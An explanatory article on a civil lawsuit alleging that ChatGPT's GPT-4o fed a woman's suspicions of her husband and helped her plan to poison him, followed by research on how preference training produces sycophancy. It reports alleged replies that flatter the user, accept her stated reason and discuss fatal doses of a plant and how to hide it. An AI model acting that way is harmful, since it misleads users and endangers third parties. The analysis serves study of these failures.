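# Long ChatGPT conversations and sycophancy as the alleged mechanism in the Gates poisoning lawsuit

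## The lawsuit, the dropped criminal case and the basic terms

*Gates v. OpenAI* is a civil lawsuit over an alleged attempt to poison James Gates in North Carolina in 2025. Gates, the plaintiff, alleges that the chatbot ChatGPT fed his wife Cheryl's suspicions about him over months of conversation and then helped her plan to kill him. The defendants are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Prosecutors dropped the criminal charges against Cheryl Gates in April 2026, and no court has convicted her of anything.

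Gates filed the suit in the Superior Court in San Francisco as case CGC-26-641965, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*, which draws partly on other outlets. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reports nine causes of action, which are separate legal grounds for finding the defendants liable. A civil court can award money or order a company to change its conduct, but it cannot send anyone to prison, and a judgment against OpenAI would not convict Cheryl Gates of a crime.

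Sources disagree on the filing date. Both newspapers give Thursday 5 November 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists a Gates complaint in the same court dated 14 October. That article appeared on 18 October, so a complaint was probably in circulation some weeks before the newspapers reported it. The case seems to be one of four that Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy organisation, filed with other lawyers on 14 October for people who say OpenAI's products harmed them. The group had already brought a dozen complaints against the company in California. Many of those are now in a coordinated proceeding, which puts similar California civil cases before one judge, and Tech Justice Law expects the new suits to join them.

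Gates alleges that ChatGPT fuelled his wife's delusions that he was abusive and meant to leave her with nothing after a divorce, and that it then produced a "personalized plan" for killing him and escaping punishment, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. He blames OpenAI, which he says values engagement (the time and attention people give a product) above safety. He holds the GPT-4o model responsible, according to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, kept it as ChatGPT's default until August 2025 and has since retired it.

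### The events of 2025 and the arrest

Cheryl Gates worked as a paediatric occupational therapist for Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools. According to the complaint, she routinely used ChatGPT for work and household questions before she began asking it about her marriage, which was heading for divorce. The couple were living apart by October 2025, according to a police affidavit cited in The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*.

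James Gates alleges that he fell violently ill that summer without knowing why. He describes heart symptoms, jitteriness, abdominal pain, weakness and confusion so severe that he could not write a coherent text message. According to the affidavit, as reported in NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025), he gave police evidence of his condition and of a controlled substance in a drink for two dates, 12 July and 18 August. He did not go to hospital or seek medical treatment. CrimeOnline's *NC School Employee Charged With Poisoning Ex-Husband* (2025), which relies on the local television station WSOC, describes an incident on 8 July in which he took a sip of a drink that tasted odd.

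Gates says that in September he found a handwritten note listing substances and amounts, some of them marked "lethal". Two reminders were written at the top, "clear all convos" and "log out of chat GPT". Gates says the note led him to suspect that his wife was trying to poison him, and he went to the police. The report number that police later published begins with 20250901, which suggests that they took a first report on 1 September.

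Police first arrested Cheryl Gates on 7 October for stalking and damage to property, then released her, according to CBS News' *North Carolina school therapist accused of trying to poison husband's energy drink*, which relied on the local station WBTV. In court documents that WBTV reviewed, she was accused of breaking her husband's window and putting a tracking device on his vehicle. The next day he applied for custody of their two children. Detectives arrested her again on 10 October, and the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *CMS Employee Charged with Attempted Murder* (2025) lists four charges: attempted murder, contaminating food or drink to incapacitate someone, stalking, and damage to property. She remained in custody without bond. Her lawyer told WSOC that he was still getting to know the case and asked people to keep an open mind.

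The affidavit behind the arrest is a sworn statement of an officer's grounds for suspicion. It has to show probable cause, a far lower standard than proof at trial, and the defence has no part in writing it. The officer stated that Cheryl Gates had used ChatGPT between 8 July and 29 September to research lethal and incapacitating drug combinations. The officer also stated that investigators had pieced together a plan from email, ChatGPT, Meta messages and Apple records, and had collected medications and equipment from her work space at home.

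If the first incident took place on 12 July, the alleged research began four days earlier. If WSOC's date is right, the alleged research began on the day of the incident, so any planning with ChatGPT must have been very quick or started before the period in the affidavit. GPT-4o stopped being ChatGPT's default in August, so chat records would be needed in the lawsuit to establish which model wrote the replies in the last weeks of that period.

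The police account, as the press quoted it, is also narrower than the lawsuit. It describes a suspect using ChatGPT to look things up. The claim that the chatbot influenced her beliefs about her husband, and so helped cause a wish to harm him, comes from the civil complaint a year later. Evidence that she asked about poisons would support the police account but would not prove this larger claim.

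### What the dismissal establishes

Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence, according to Charlotte court filings described by Daily Pioneer. When the lawsuit became news in November, the district attorney's office declined to comment, and a lawyer for Cheryl Gates did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

A dismissal of this kind is a prosecutor's decision about what the state can prove. It is not an acquittal, because no trial jury has heard the evidence, but Cheryl Gates is still presumed innocent. Prosecutors may be able to charge her again. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, explained in a report on an unrelated Charlotte case that a dismissal for insufficient evidence removes the charges for the time being and does not always rule out a later prosecution. Hoodline is not a legal authority, but its explanation fits the general American rule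 that the ban on trying a person twice applies only once a trial has begun.

The stated ground does not specify which part of the case was too weak, but the published record suggests some possibilities. Gates saw no doctor, so there may be no medical findings from the days when he felt ill. The Independent noted after the arrest that it was unclear what kind of drugs had gone into the drink. Intent may also have been a problem, because attempted murder requires an intention to kill, and the passage of the arrest warrant that news outlets quoted alleges an intention to cause a blackout or incapacitation. The weakness could also have been something the press never reported.

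The dismissal of the criminal case does not automatically hurt Gates's suit against OpenAI. He is suing different parties over different conduct, and a civil plaintiff generally has to show only that his account is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The dismissal also has no bearing on the wording of ChatGPT's replies, some of which he has reportedly filed as screenshots. But he has to connect those replies to an injury, and if the state could not assemble a convincing case that someone poisoned him, OpenAI's lawyers will probably press on the same weak points.

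OpenAI has said little about the facts. The company did not respond to NTD's request for comment in October 2025. In November 2026 a spokesperson called safety a top priority and said, "We banned this user", adding that OpenAI had given information to law enforcement for the investigation. The statement, as reported, gives no date for the ban. If OpenAI's own systems flagged the account while the conversations were going on, the ban would be evidence that a safeguard worked at least in part. But the company may have acted only after the alleged harm, when police or reporters drew attention to the account. In other pending cases, chatbot companies have argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech, which is a legal question separate from the facts of this case.

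### How a chat works

Whether a chatbot could have had the effect Gates describes depends on how it produces its replies. ChatGPT is an application built around a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how writing tends to continue. Given some text, the model calculates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete. Further training gives the replies their helpful, conversational manner.

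A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. A multi-turn conversation is a chat of many turns in which each reply depends on what came before. The model seems to remember the conversation because, each time the user sends a message, the application assembles a single text containing standing instructions from OpenAI, followed by the earlier turns and the new message. The model writes its reply from that whole text, which is one turn longer each time.

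If a man mentions in his first message that his sister cannot eat nuts and asks for a cake recipe in his tenth, the model can leave out the almonds because the first message is still part of the text it processes. Mistakes persist in the same way. If the model wrongly wrote in its third reply that the sister could not have milk either, its tenth reply may well avoid butter for no reason, because that sentence is also part of the text. The model has no separate record of which statements somebody checked and which it merely produced. In a conversation about a marriage, a reply that treats a suspicion as fact can likewise become part of the material for every later reply.

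A model's context window is the text it can read when it writes a reply. The window has a fixed maximum size, which depends on the model and the subscription. If a long conversation outgrows it, the application has to drop or shorten something, usually the oldest turns. Later replies in a very long chat may therefore not reflect an important qualification the user gave at the start, and nothing on the screen shows when it was dropped.

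A new chat starts without the previous conversation, and training does not update the model between chats. The exception is ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries information about a user into later chats by adding it to the text the model reads. This information can be notes, such as the user's job or her children's names, or details drawn from older chats. Memory is selective, so it might keep the statement that a user's husband is spying on her but lose the hesitant way she first put it.

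"Months of conversation" could mean one very long chat or dozens of short ones. In a single long chat, the model would be exposed to its own earlier replies at every turn, which would not happen across separate chats unless memory linked them. The handwritten note's reminder to clear "all convos" hints at several chats, but it is weak evidence of how the months of use were divided. The chat records would settle the question, which affects which experiments bear on the case because researchers who study long conversations usually study a single unbroken one.

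### Refusals and filters

OpenAI uses several kinds of safeguards, or measures meant to prevent harmful replies. The most visible is the refusal, in which the model declines all or part of a request. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other reply, not by checking a list of forbidden subjects. Training has made "I can't help with that" the likely continuation after certain kinds of text. Because the likely continuation depends on everything in the context window, the model may refuse a question in one chat and answer it fully in another where the user has given an innocent reason for asking.

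A filter is a separate program that checks a user's messages before they reach the model, or the model's replies before they reach the user, and can block or flag them. It can stop a reply that the model has already written, so it offers some protection when training fails. But a filter that checks one message at a time can pass a question that looks ordinary in isolation, even if a person who had read the preceding fifty turns would be alarmed.

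Account review works more slowly. Staff or automated systems look at how someone has used the service and can suspend or ban the user. In its statement about the Gates case, OpenAI addressed only account review, not whether the model ever refused any of Cheryl Gates's requests or whether a filter flagged her messages at the time.

### Sycophancy

The central term in the case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's real interests. The term describes a pattern in the model's replies, whatever causes it. Unlike the everyday word, it does not imply a motive, such as hoping for a favour.

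A gardener in Minnesota might tell a chatbot in late February that the week has been mild and she is going to plant her tomatoes outside. An accurate reply would warn her that frost will almost certainly kill them. A sycophantic reply would praise her feel for the seasons and offer a planting plan. If she then mentioned that her neighbour thinks it is too early, the chatbot would answer that some people are overcautious and that she knows her own garden best. Both replies would be friendly, but they would encourage her to plant tomatoes she is about to lose and to dismiss her neighbour, who is right, before he can explain why.

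A chatbot can sympathise with someone who is frightened or angry without being sycophantic, and can still point out that it has heard only one account of events. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic either, so sycophancy is hard to judge from a single reply. To call a reply about a marriage sycophantic, a reader needs some idea of what was true, or at least of what the chatbot had grounds to believe. Gates alleges that ChatGPT "acted as an echo chamber and amplifier" for false beliefs about him. This is accurate only if his wife's suspicions were false, and the public record contains very little from her side.

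Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in a separate case on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general also cite the sycophancy of some of the company's models as evidence that it manipulates users and builds dependency.

Sycophancy and a failed refusal are different faults, and a chatbot can have either without the other. It might endorse every suspicion a user voices about her husband but still decline to discuss poisons, or it might answer a question about poisons without flattery. Gates alleges both faults in the same conversations. His theory is strongest if accepting his wife's view of the marriage made the chatbot more likely to accept her stated reasons for asking about poison.

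## What the complaint says about the conversations

### The alleged course of the chats

According to the allegations described in Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*, Cheryl Gates first talked to ChatGPT about work and the household, then about her marriage and her fear that her husband was spying on her and planned to leave her and the children with nothing. She later allegedly asked whether a certain plant was poisonous, presenting the question as self-protection by saying that her husband might feed it to her without her noticing.

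Gates alleges that ChatGPT then explained how much of the plant could be fatal and how someone might hide it. His wife allegedly also asked whether the poison would show up in an autopsy report. The conversations allegedly ended in a "personalized plan" for murder, according to Law360's summary of the suit. Law360 puts the plan after the delusions but does not say how it relates to the questions about the plant.

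Daily Pioneer doesn't report the dates of these stages, the number of conversations, or how long any of them stayed open. Months of use could mean one exchange a week or several hours a day, and the heavier use would give much more opportunity for influence.

The police affidavit places her research into drugs between 8 July and 29 September 2025. If the complaint has the order right, the conversations about the marriage started earlier. WSOC-TV's *Domestic violence expert says CMS employee poisoning case reveals critical warning signs* reports that the couple separated in August, so the alleged research began while they were still together. That timing is consistent with her planning an attack before the marriage ended, and also with her still being with a man she feared.

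Gates alleges that the chatbot first fed his wife's distrust of him, and that this distrust led to her questions about poison. His theory depends on that order. If she already fully distrusted him before she mentioned him to ChatGPT, or if she asked about poisons before she asked about the marriage, the chatbot would have had much less to do with any wish to harm him. A dated record of the chats would settle the order fairly quickly.

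### Four claims in one account

The complaint makes four claims about ChatGPT: that it validated Cheryl Gates's beliefs about her husband, accepted her stated reason for asking about poison, supplied harmful information, and encouraged the act. A court could accept some of these and reject others. The claims about validation and encouragement bear on why she might have wanted to hurt him, and the claim about information on whether she would have known how. ChatGPT's alleged acceptance of her stated reason may explain why it went from discussing her marriage to answering questions about poison.

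#### Validating her beliefs

The main quoted support for the validation claim is the complaint's description of ChatGPT as an "echo chamber and amplifier", "feeding Cheryl's increasing mistrust and delusions". This is the plaintiff's account of the replies, and Daily Pioneer quotes no reply in which ChatGPT discussed the marriage. Sycophancy would explain validation more directly than it would explain the other three claims, but validation has the least published evidence of the four.

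An echo chamber and an amplifier would also look different in a chat log. Suppose a woman writes that her husband has changed the password on his phone. If the chatbot replies that this must be worrying, it is being sympathetic. If it replies that he is probably hiding something, it is agreeing with a suspicion she has only hinted at. If it adds that people often do this while moving money before a divorce, it has given her a new suspicion. To show amplification, Gates would need replies of the last kind, ideally followed by messages in which his wife repeated the new idea as her own. A record of her becoming more suspicious over time would not be enough, because distrust can grow in a failing marriage without a chatbot.

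Some of the beliefs that the complaint calls delusions are easier to check than others. A forensic examination of phones and computers might show whether he was spying on her. The fear that he would leave her with nothing is a prediction about a divorce settlement, and it can be exaggerated without being a delusion. The third belief, in Law360's summary, is that he was abusive. WSOC-TV reports that both parties made claims of domestic violence in their custody dispute, so the couple were contesting in another court what the complaint calls a delusion. Their claims do not establish that either of them was violent. Daily Pioneer does not mention a medical diagnosis to support the word "delusion".

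Cheryl Gates allegedly placed a tracking device on his vehicle, on 28 September according to WSOC-TV. The device would not show whether he had been watching her.

#### Accepting her stated reason

There is better evidence that ChatGPT accepted her explanation. When she asked about an autopsy, it allegedly called this "a critical question" and wrote that she was asking "for exactly the right reason". This is the only reply Daily Pioneer quotes word for word.

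Her questions about the plant were dual-use, meaning that the answers could help someone prevent a poisoning or commit one. A person who fears being poisoned has good reason to ask what is dangerous and what the symptoms are. A chatbot that treated every such question as evidence of intent to harm would fail people in real danger. Elyse Hamilton-Childers, who coordinates a team that reviews domestic violence deaths in Mecklenburg County, told WSOC-TV that most of its cases involved a pattern of abuse before the killing. This suggests that a stated fear of a partner deserves a serious response. Hamilton-Childers was not involved in the Gates investigation and did not suggest that James Gates had abused his wife.

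The autopsy question fits the stated reason less well. Someone who wants to survive a poisoning needs to know the symptoms, where to get help and what a doctor can test for. Whether a pathologist would find the poison matters only after a death. A frightened woman might still ask, perhaps to be sure that her killer would be caught, but the question is at least as natural for someone planning a poisoning. A careful reply would have addressed the shift from surviving a poisoning to detecting one after death.

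The quoted reply goes beyond giving her the benefit of the doubt, which a model can do without flattery. ChatGPT had only what she had typed to go on, yet it affirmed that her reason was the right one and complimented her on it. Sycophancy is a good explanation for that sentence, but a less certain one for the rest of the reply, which Daily Pioneer does not report. The rest might have answered the question in full or told her to call the police.

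An experiment could test whether flattery influenced the model's answer. Experts could give the same model the autopsy question with her stated reason, without any reason, and with the earlier conversation about the marriage removed. If it answered in all three cases, her explanation made no difference and the fault lay in how the model handled questions about poison generally. If it answered only after the long conversation about her husband, Gates would have evidence that the conversation contributed to the answer, as his theory requires. OpenAI would have to provide the retired model, along with the system instructions and memory from the time.

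#### Supplying harmful information

Screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly show ChatGPT discussing fatal amounts of the plant and ways to hide it. If the screenshots are genuine, they are strong evidence that safeguards failed, because advice on hiding a poison does little to protect anyone. Daily Pioneer only paraphrases these replies, so it is hard to tell how specific they were. A general remark that people may not taste a substance in food would be much less serious than instructions for hiding it.

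Sycophancy alone does not explain this claim, because failing to refuse a request for dangerous information is a separate fault. Sycophancy could contribute only indirectly, by making such a request look legitimate.

Gates must also connect the information to his alleged injury. The reported screenshots concern a plant, but the arrest warrant, quoted in Court TV's *School therapist accused of poisoning husband's energy drink*, alleged that his wife, Cheryl Gates, contaminated a drink with prescription medications. According to NTD, the affidavit mentions research into drug combinations as well as several natural poisons. The exchanges about drugs would therefore matter more to his injury claim than the one about the plant. Without the drug exchanges, he would have evidence that ChatGPT gave his wife dangerous information and evidence that he fell ill, but no evidence linking the two.

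OpenAI could also point out that some of the information is easy to find. NTD's article cited MedlinePlus, the Mayo Clinic and Mount Sinai Hospital on the poisons in the affidavit. Medical reference pages contain warnings that a plant is dangerous, but they do not normally discuss how to hide it from a particular person or answer follow-up questions. The comparison with a reference page is weaker if the replies closely addressed his wife's circumstances.

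#### Encouraging the act

None of the ChatGPT replies quoted in Daily Pioneer urges Cheryl Gates to hurt her husband. The closest thing to evidence of encouragement is the phrase "personalized plan", quoted by Law360. It could come from the lawyers or from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT used the phrase, the surrounding text would show whether it presented the plan as a way to kill her husband or to stay safe from him.

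The reply about "exactly the right reason" is weak evidence that ChatGPT encouraged murder. If ChatGPT took her explanation at face value, it was praising self-protection. The more convincingly Gates shows that ChatGPT accepted this explanation, the harder it becomes to argue from the same replies that it encouraged murder. He can prove both only if his wife's messages at some point made it plain that she intended to harm him and ChatGPT kept helping. The messages around that point would be the most important in the record.

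If the messages did become explicit, sycophancy could explain replies that approved of the plan, while replies that only carried out her requests could be explained by compliance. Chatbots are trained to do what users ask, so a model whose refusal training fails may complete a harmful task without endorsing the user's views.

### Selection, missing text and disputed intent

The plaintiff chose the excerpts, and the full logs are not public. Lawyers may properly select evidence that supports their client's case, but the selection affects the four claims differently. One genuine reply is enough to prove that ChatGPT supplied a piece of harmful information, but a handful of screenshots cannot establish the alleged pattern of it acting as an echo chamber for months.

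If a lawyer selected the worst 20 replies from a record of 2,000, a reader who saw only those 20 could not tell whether the chatbot agreed with the user almost every time, or suggested a counsellor in 300 replies, questioned her evidence in 200 more and failed badly on a few occasions. OpenAI could mislead readers in the opposite direction by publishing 20 cautious replies. In a fair test, independent readers would code every reply about the marriage, or a random sample of them, by whether it endorsed, questioned or added to what she had written.

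A screenshot also cuts off the surrounding conversation. It may lack a date, the message that prompted the reply, or an earlier instruction from the user, such as a request to answer as a character in a novel. Nothing in the published account suggests that Cheryl Gates gave such an instruction, but only the complete chats could rule it out. OpenAI said it banned "this user", which indicates that the company found an account to ban but does not confirm the wording of any reply.

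Daily Pioneer does not explain how Gates obtained the screenshots. The handwritten note includes a reminder to clear "all convos", so some chats may no longer appear in the account. Police or OpenAI may still have copies. Gates's lawyers can ask for them in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other.

Cheryl Gates's intent is the hardest thing to establish from the record. She is not a party to the suit, and her account of the messages could change their meaning. If prosecutors can still charge her again, she may refuse to testify because her answers could incriminate her. Lawyers on both sides would then have to argue about her intent from her messages to ChatGPT.

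The messages can be read in several ways. She may have been afraid throughout and never have planned to harm anyone, in which case the claim that ChatGPT helped her poison her husband fails, however flattering its replies were. If the fear was a cover story from the start, ChatGPT gave information to someone who was lying about her fear. Sycophancy might have made the deception easier, but it would not have created the motive. Gates's theory that ChatGPT influenced her is strongest if her fear was sincere but unfounded, grew through the conversations and later turned into a plan.

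The handwritten note is also inconclusive. Its instructions to clear the chats and log out suggest that the writer wanted to hide the chats. Someone planning a crime would want that, but so might anyone in a hostile divorce who had written frankly about her husband. The list of substances and amounts marked "lethal" is much harder to explain innocently. If those amounts matched figures in the chats, the note would be strong evidence that its writer had used ChatGPT's answers.

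### Which model wrote the replies

Tom's Guide reports that the suit blames GPT-4o, so Gates needs to show that this model produced the replies he relies on. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default on 7 August 2025. The affidavit covers 84 days, 30 before the change and 54 from that day onwards. Gates says he was poisoned on 12 July, before the change, and on 18 August, eleven days after it.

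The default model is the one that answers when the user has not chosen another. Paying subscribers could select other models before August, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for them soon after the change. The date of a reply is therefore evidence of which model wrote it, but not proof. Knowing Cheryl Gates's subscription type and settings would narrow the possibilities.

The same chat can also contain replies from two models. If a user returns to an old conversation after the default model has changed, the new model writes the next reply with the old model's replies in its context window. If GPT-4o had agreed in July that a husband was spying on his wife, that reply could still have been in the context window in September, and it might have contributed to a harmful reply from the newer model.

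The wording of the replies is weak evidence that GPT-4o wrote them, because many chatbots praise users' questions and people can imitate the style. OpenAI's server records would be better evidence, as would a ChatGPT data export, which normally includes a time and a model label for each reply. If the screenshots lack this information, Gates will probably need the export or the server records to attribute each reply to GPT-4o.

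The attribution to GPT-4o is probably safest for the conversations about the marriage. According to the complaint, they came before the questions about poison, so many of them may date from the months when GPT-4o was the default. The attribution is less certain for the later questions. If GPT-4o's successor answered some of them, that alone would not free OpenAI from the lawsuit, since OpenAI made that model too. But Gates could not simply use evidence about GPT-4o's sycophancy to explain the successor's behaviour.

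### The causes of action

Hindustan Times reports that the Gates suit has nine causes of action. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from another suit over GPT-4o in the same court, is a partial guide to them. It has seven, so at least two of Gates's nine have no counterpart in it, and the others may also differ. The table lists the seven Lines grounds, what each generally requires, and how much each would depend on sycophancy in a case like Gates's.

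| Ground in the Lines complaint | What the plaintiff generally has to show | Dependence on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability: design defect | A defect in the design caused the harm, even if the maker was careful | High if the alleged defect is excessive agreement; low if it is a failure to refuse |
| Strict product liability: failure to warn | The maker gave no adequate warning of a risk it knew or could have known about | High if the warning should have covered the reinforcement of false beliefs |
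| Negligence: design defect | The maker did not take reasonable care over the design | As for strict liability, with added weight on what OpenAI knew about the fault |
| Negligence: failure to warn | A reasonably careful maker would have given a warning | High if the risk in question is sycophancy |
| Negligence: California business code | The defendant carelessly broke a duty connected with the code | Uncertain, because the title of the claim does not identify the provision |
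| Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice cost the plaintiff money or property | Partial: a false statement about safety could be deceptive whatever caused the replies |
| Negligent undertaking | The defendant took on a protective task, performed it carelessly and so contributed to the harm | Low: the claim can rest on monitoring and other safeguards |

Strict liability and negligence differ mainly in how much the company's conduct matters. Under strict liability a court asks whether the product was defective, while under negligence it asks whether the company took reasonable care, so internal warnings, test results and the timing of decisions become important. A finding that GPT-4o was sycophantic would help Gates with either claim, but for negligence he would also want evidence that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that sycophancy could lead to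 this kind of harm.

The claims about warnings are especially difficult because the injured person was not the user. An on-screen notice that long conversations can reinforce false beliefs would have reached Cheryl Gates, not her husband. It might have made her more cautious if she was sincerely mistaken about him, but it would probably have changed nothing if she had already decided to poison him. These claims therefore depend partly on her intent, which is disputed, even though they seem to concern only OpenAI's conduct.

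Negligent undertaking is the ground least tied to the alleged mechanism, because Gates could bring this claim even if every ChatGPT reply about the marriage had been balanced and cautious. He could argue that OpenAI took on the task of watching for dangerous use, did it badly, and left someone exposed to harm. The important facts would be whether and when OpenAI's systems first flagged his wife's account, and what the company did next.

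Even if Gates proved that safeguards failed, he would still have to prove causation. In California, a personal injury plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct or product was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Gates could try to meet that standard by showing that ChatGPT strengthened false beliefs that led his wife to attack him, or that she used information from ChatGPT in the attack. Only the first argument depends on something like sycophancy, but the second requires proof that a poisoning took place and that ChatGPT's answers contributed to it.

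## The 2025 GPT-4o update and how training produced sycophancy

Gates's claim that ChatGPT strengthened his wife's false beliefs assumes that GPT-4o tended to agree with users who were wrong. It plainly did for a few days in April 2025, after OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter and validate people too much. OpenAI withdrew the update and explained how its training had contributed to the behavior. But the withdrawal came about ten weeks before the first alleged questions about poison, so the update alone cannot account for them. The more important questions are why training pushes chatbots towards agreement and how GPT-4o behaved after the rollback.

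### From human choices to a chatbot's habits

A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. If someone types a request for a recipe, it may continue with more requests for recipes. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good replies and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. A program can't check a reply about someone's marriage the way it can check a sum, so for such replies developers rely heavily on what people prefer to read.

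To collect those preferences, they show a person a prompt with two replies and ask which is better. They use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the widely used Bradley–Terry formula that connects the numbers to the choices (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

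P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, including any earlier turns, and r is the reward model's score. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A reply that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

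The formula has no term for accuracy. The reward model learns to score accurate replies highly if people choose them, and it does the same for replies that take people's side if they tend to choose those too. A reply is often both accurate and on the user's side, and the model can't learn to separate the two qualities unless the data include enough cases where the user was wrong.

In a hypothetical example of this trade-off, a woman writes that her husband has become secretive and must be hiding money. One reply gently challenges her by pointing out that secrecy can have many causes and that a lawyer could help her find out about the accounts. The other validates her by telling her to trust her instincts. Each reply has a quality score and an approval score, which measures how much she likes reading it. The challenging reply scores 0.70 for quality and 0.50 for approval, while the validating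 reply scores 0.60 and 0.80. The total score is quality plus w times approval, where w is the weight approval carries in training.

| Weight on approval (w) | Challenging reply | Validating reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Challenging |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | Challenging |
| 1/3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 | Validating |

The validating reply scores 0.30 higher on approval and 0.10 lower on quality, so its total score is higher once w exceeds one third. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore reverses the order, although the replies are the same and nobody has decided that flattery is good.

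The last step trains the chatbot itself towards high scores. In the standard set-up, the training procedure looks for the behaviour that maximises this quantity:

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Subtracting it discourages large changes to the chatbot for the sake of higher rewards. The number β sets how strongly training favors replies with higher rewards. In the ideal case, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the results to add up to one.

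With w at 0.5, the validating reply scores only 0.05 higher. If β is 20 and both replies were equally likely at first, the validating reply's share rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If the model originally validated her only 10 per cent of the time, the share rises to 23 per cent. A small lead in score can therefore cause a large change in behaviour, and the size of the change depends partly on how readily the model agreed with people before this stage.

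Shapira and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under light training pressure, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under heavy pressure the average matters less, and a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if most agreeing replies score badly. In their experiments, such gaps in reward were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration tested.

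They also found that the effect nearly vanishes if the starting model is already confident of its answer whatever the user believes. This offers some protection when a user is mistaken about a fact such as the capital of Australia. It probably offers little when she is mistaken about her husband, because the model's only information about him comes from her.

### Do people actually prefer agreement?

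All of this depends on whether the people who compare replies reward agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early attempt to find out. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, began by measuring sycophancy in five assistants that predate GPT-4o: Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Llama 2 from Meta.

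The researchers tested the assistants on four tasks. The assistants praised an argument, poem or mathematical solution more when the user claimed to like it, and criticised it more when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but claimed to be unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. For the fourth task, the researchers wrote 300 prompts that attributed 15 famous poems to the wrong poets. The assistants frequently repeated the error, although each could name the right poet when asked directly.

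To look for a cause of sycophancy, the team took 15,000 pairs of replies from data that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which reply people had preferred. It was right for 71.3 per cent of the pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that people would prefer a reply. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

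The next experiment tested the reward model behind Claude 2 (Sharma and colleagues call it a preference model) on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a reply that convincingly agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This was partly because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the highest scorer among 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd-workers, who had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

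This reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Claude 2 was trained against it with reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes and adopted their wrong answers less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started, so the earlier stages of training probably contributed.

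A more recent study by researchers at Meta makes the human part of the explanation look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguished appropriate agreement, where the user was right, from inappropriate agreement. The researchers used the same Anthropic collection and two others. In each, they counted how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. In all three, the most common result was that both replies were equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

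The averages hide a result closer to the Gates allegations. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and minus 2.3 in Community Alignment. For contested claims on the same subjects, it was 19.6, 14.7 and 3.3 respectively. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, whereas Anthropic's crowd-workers pretended to be the user. People may well be better at recognising unhelpful flattery when it is aimed at someone else. The study did not isolate that explanation from other differences between the three datasets, but the possibility is a reason for caution about training on users' ratings of replies to their own messages.

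Training can also reward agreement without any human choosing it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an automated judge that rated replies for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the judge's instructions played those values down. The effect is modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers want, increased sycophancy overall. Preference training is thus a credible cause of sycophancy, but the amount depends on whose preferences the developer collects and how much weight they get.

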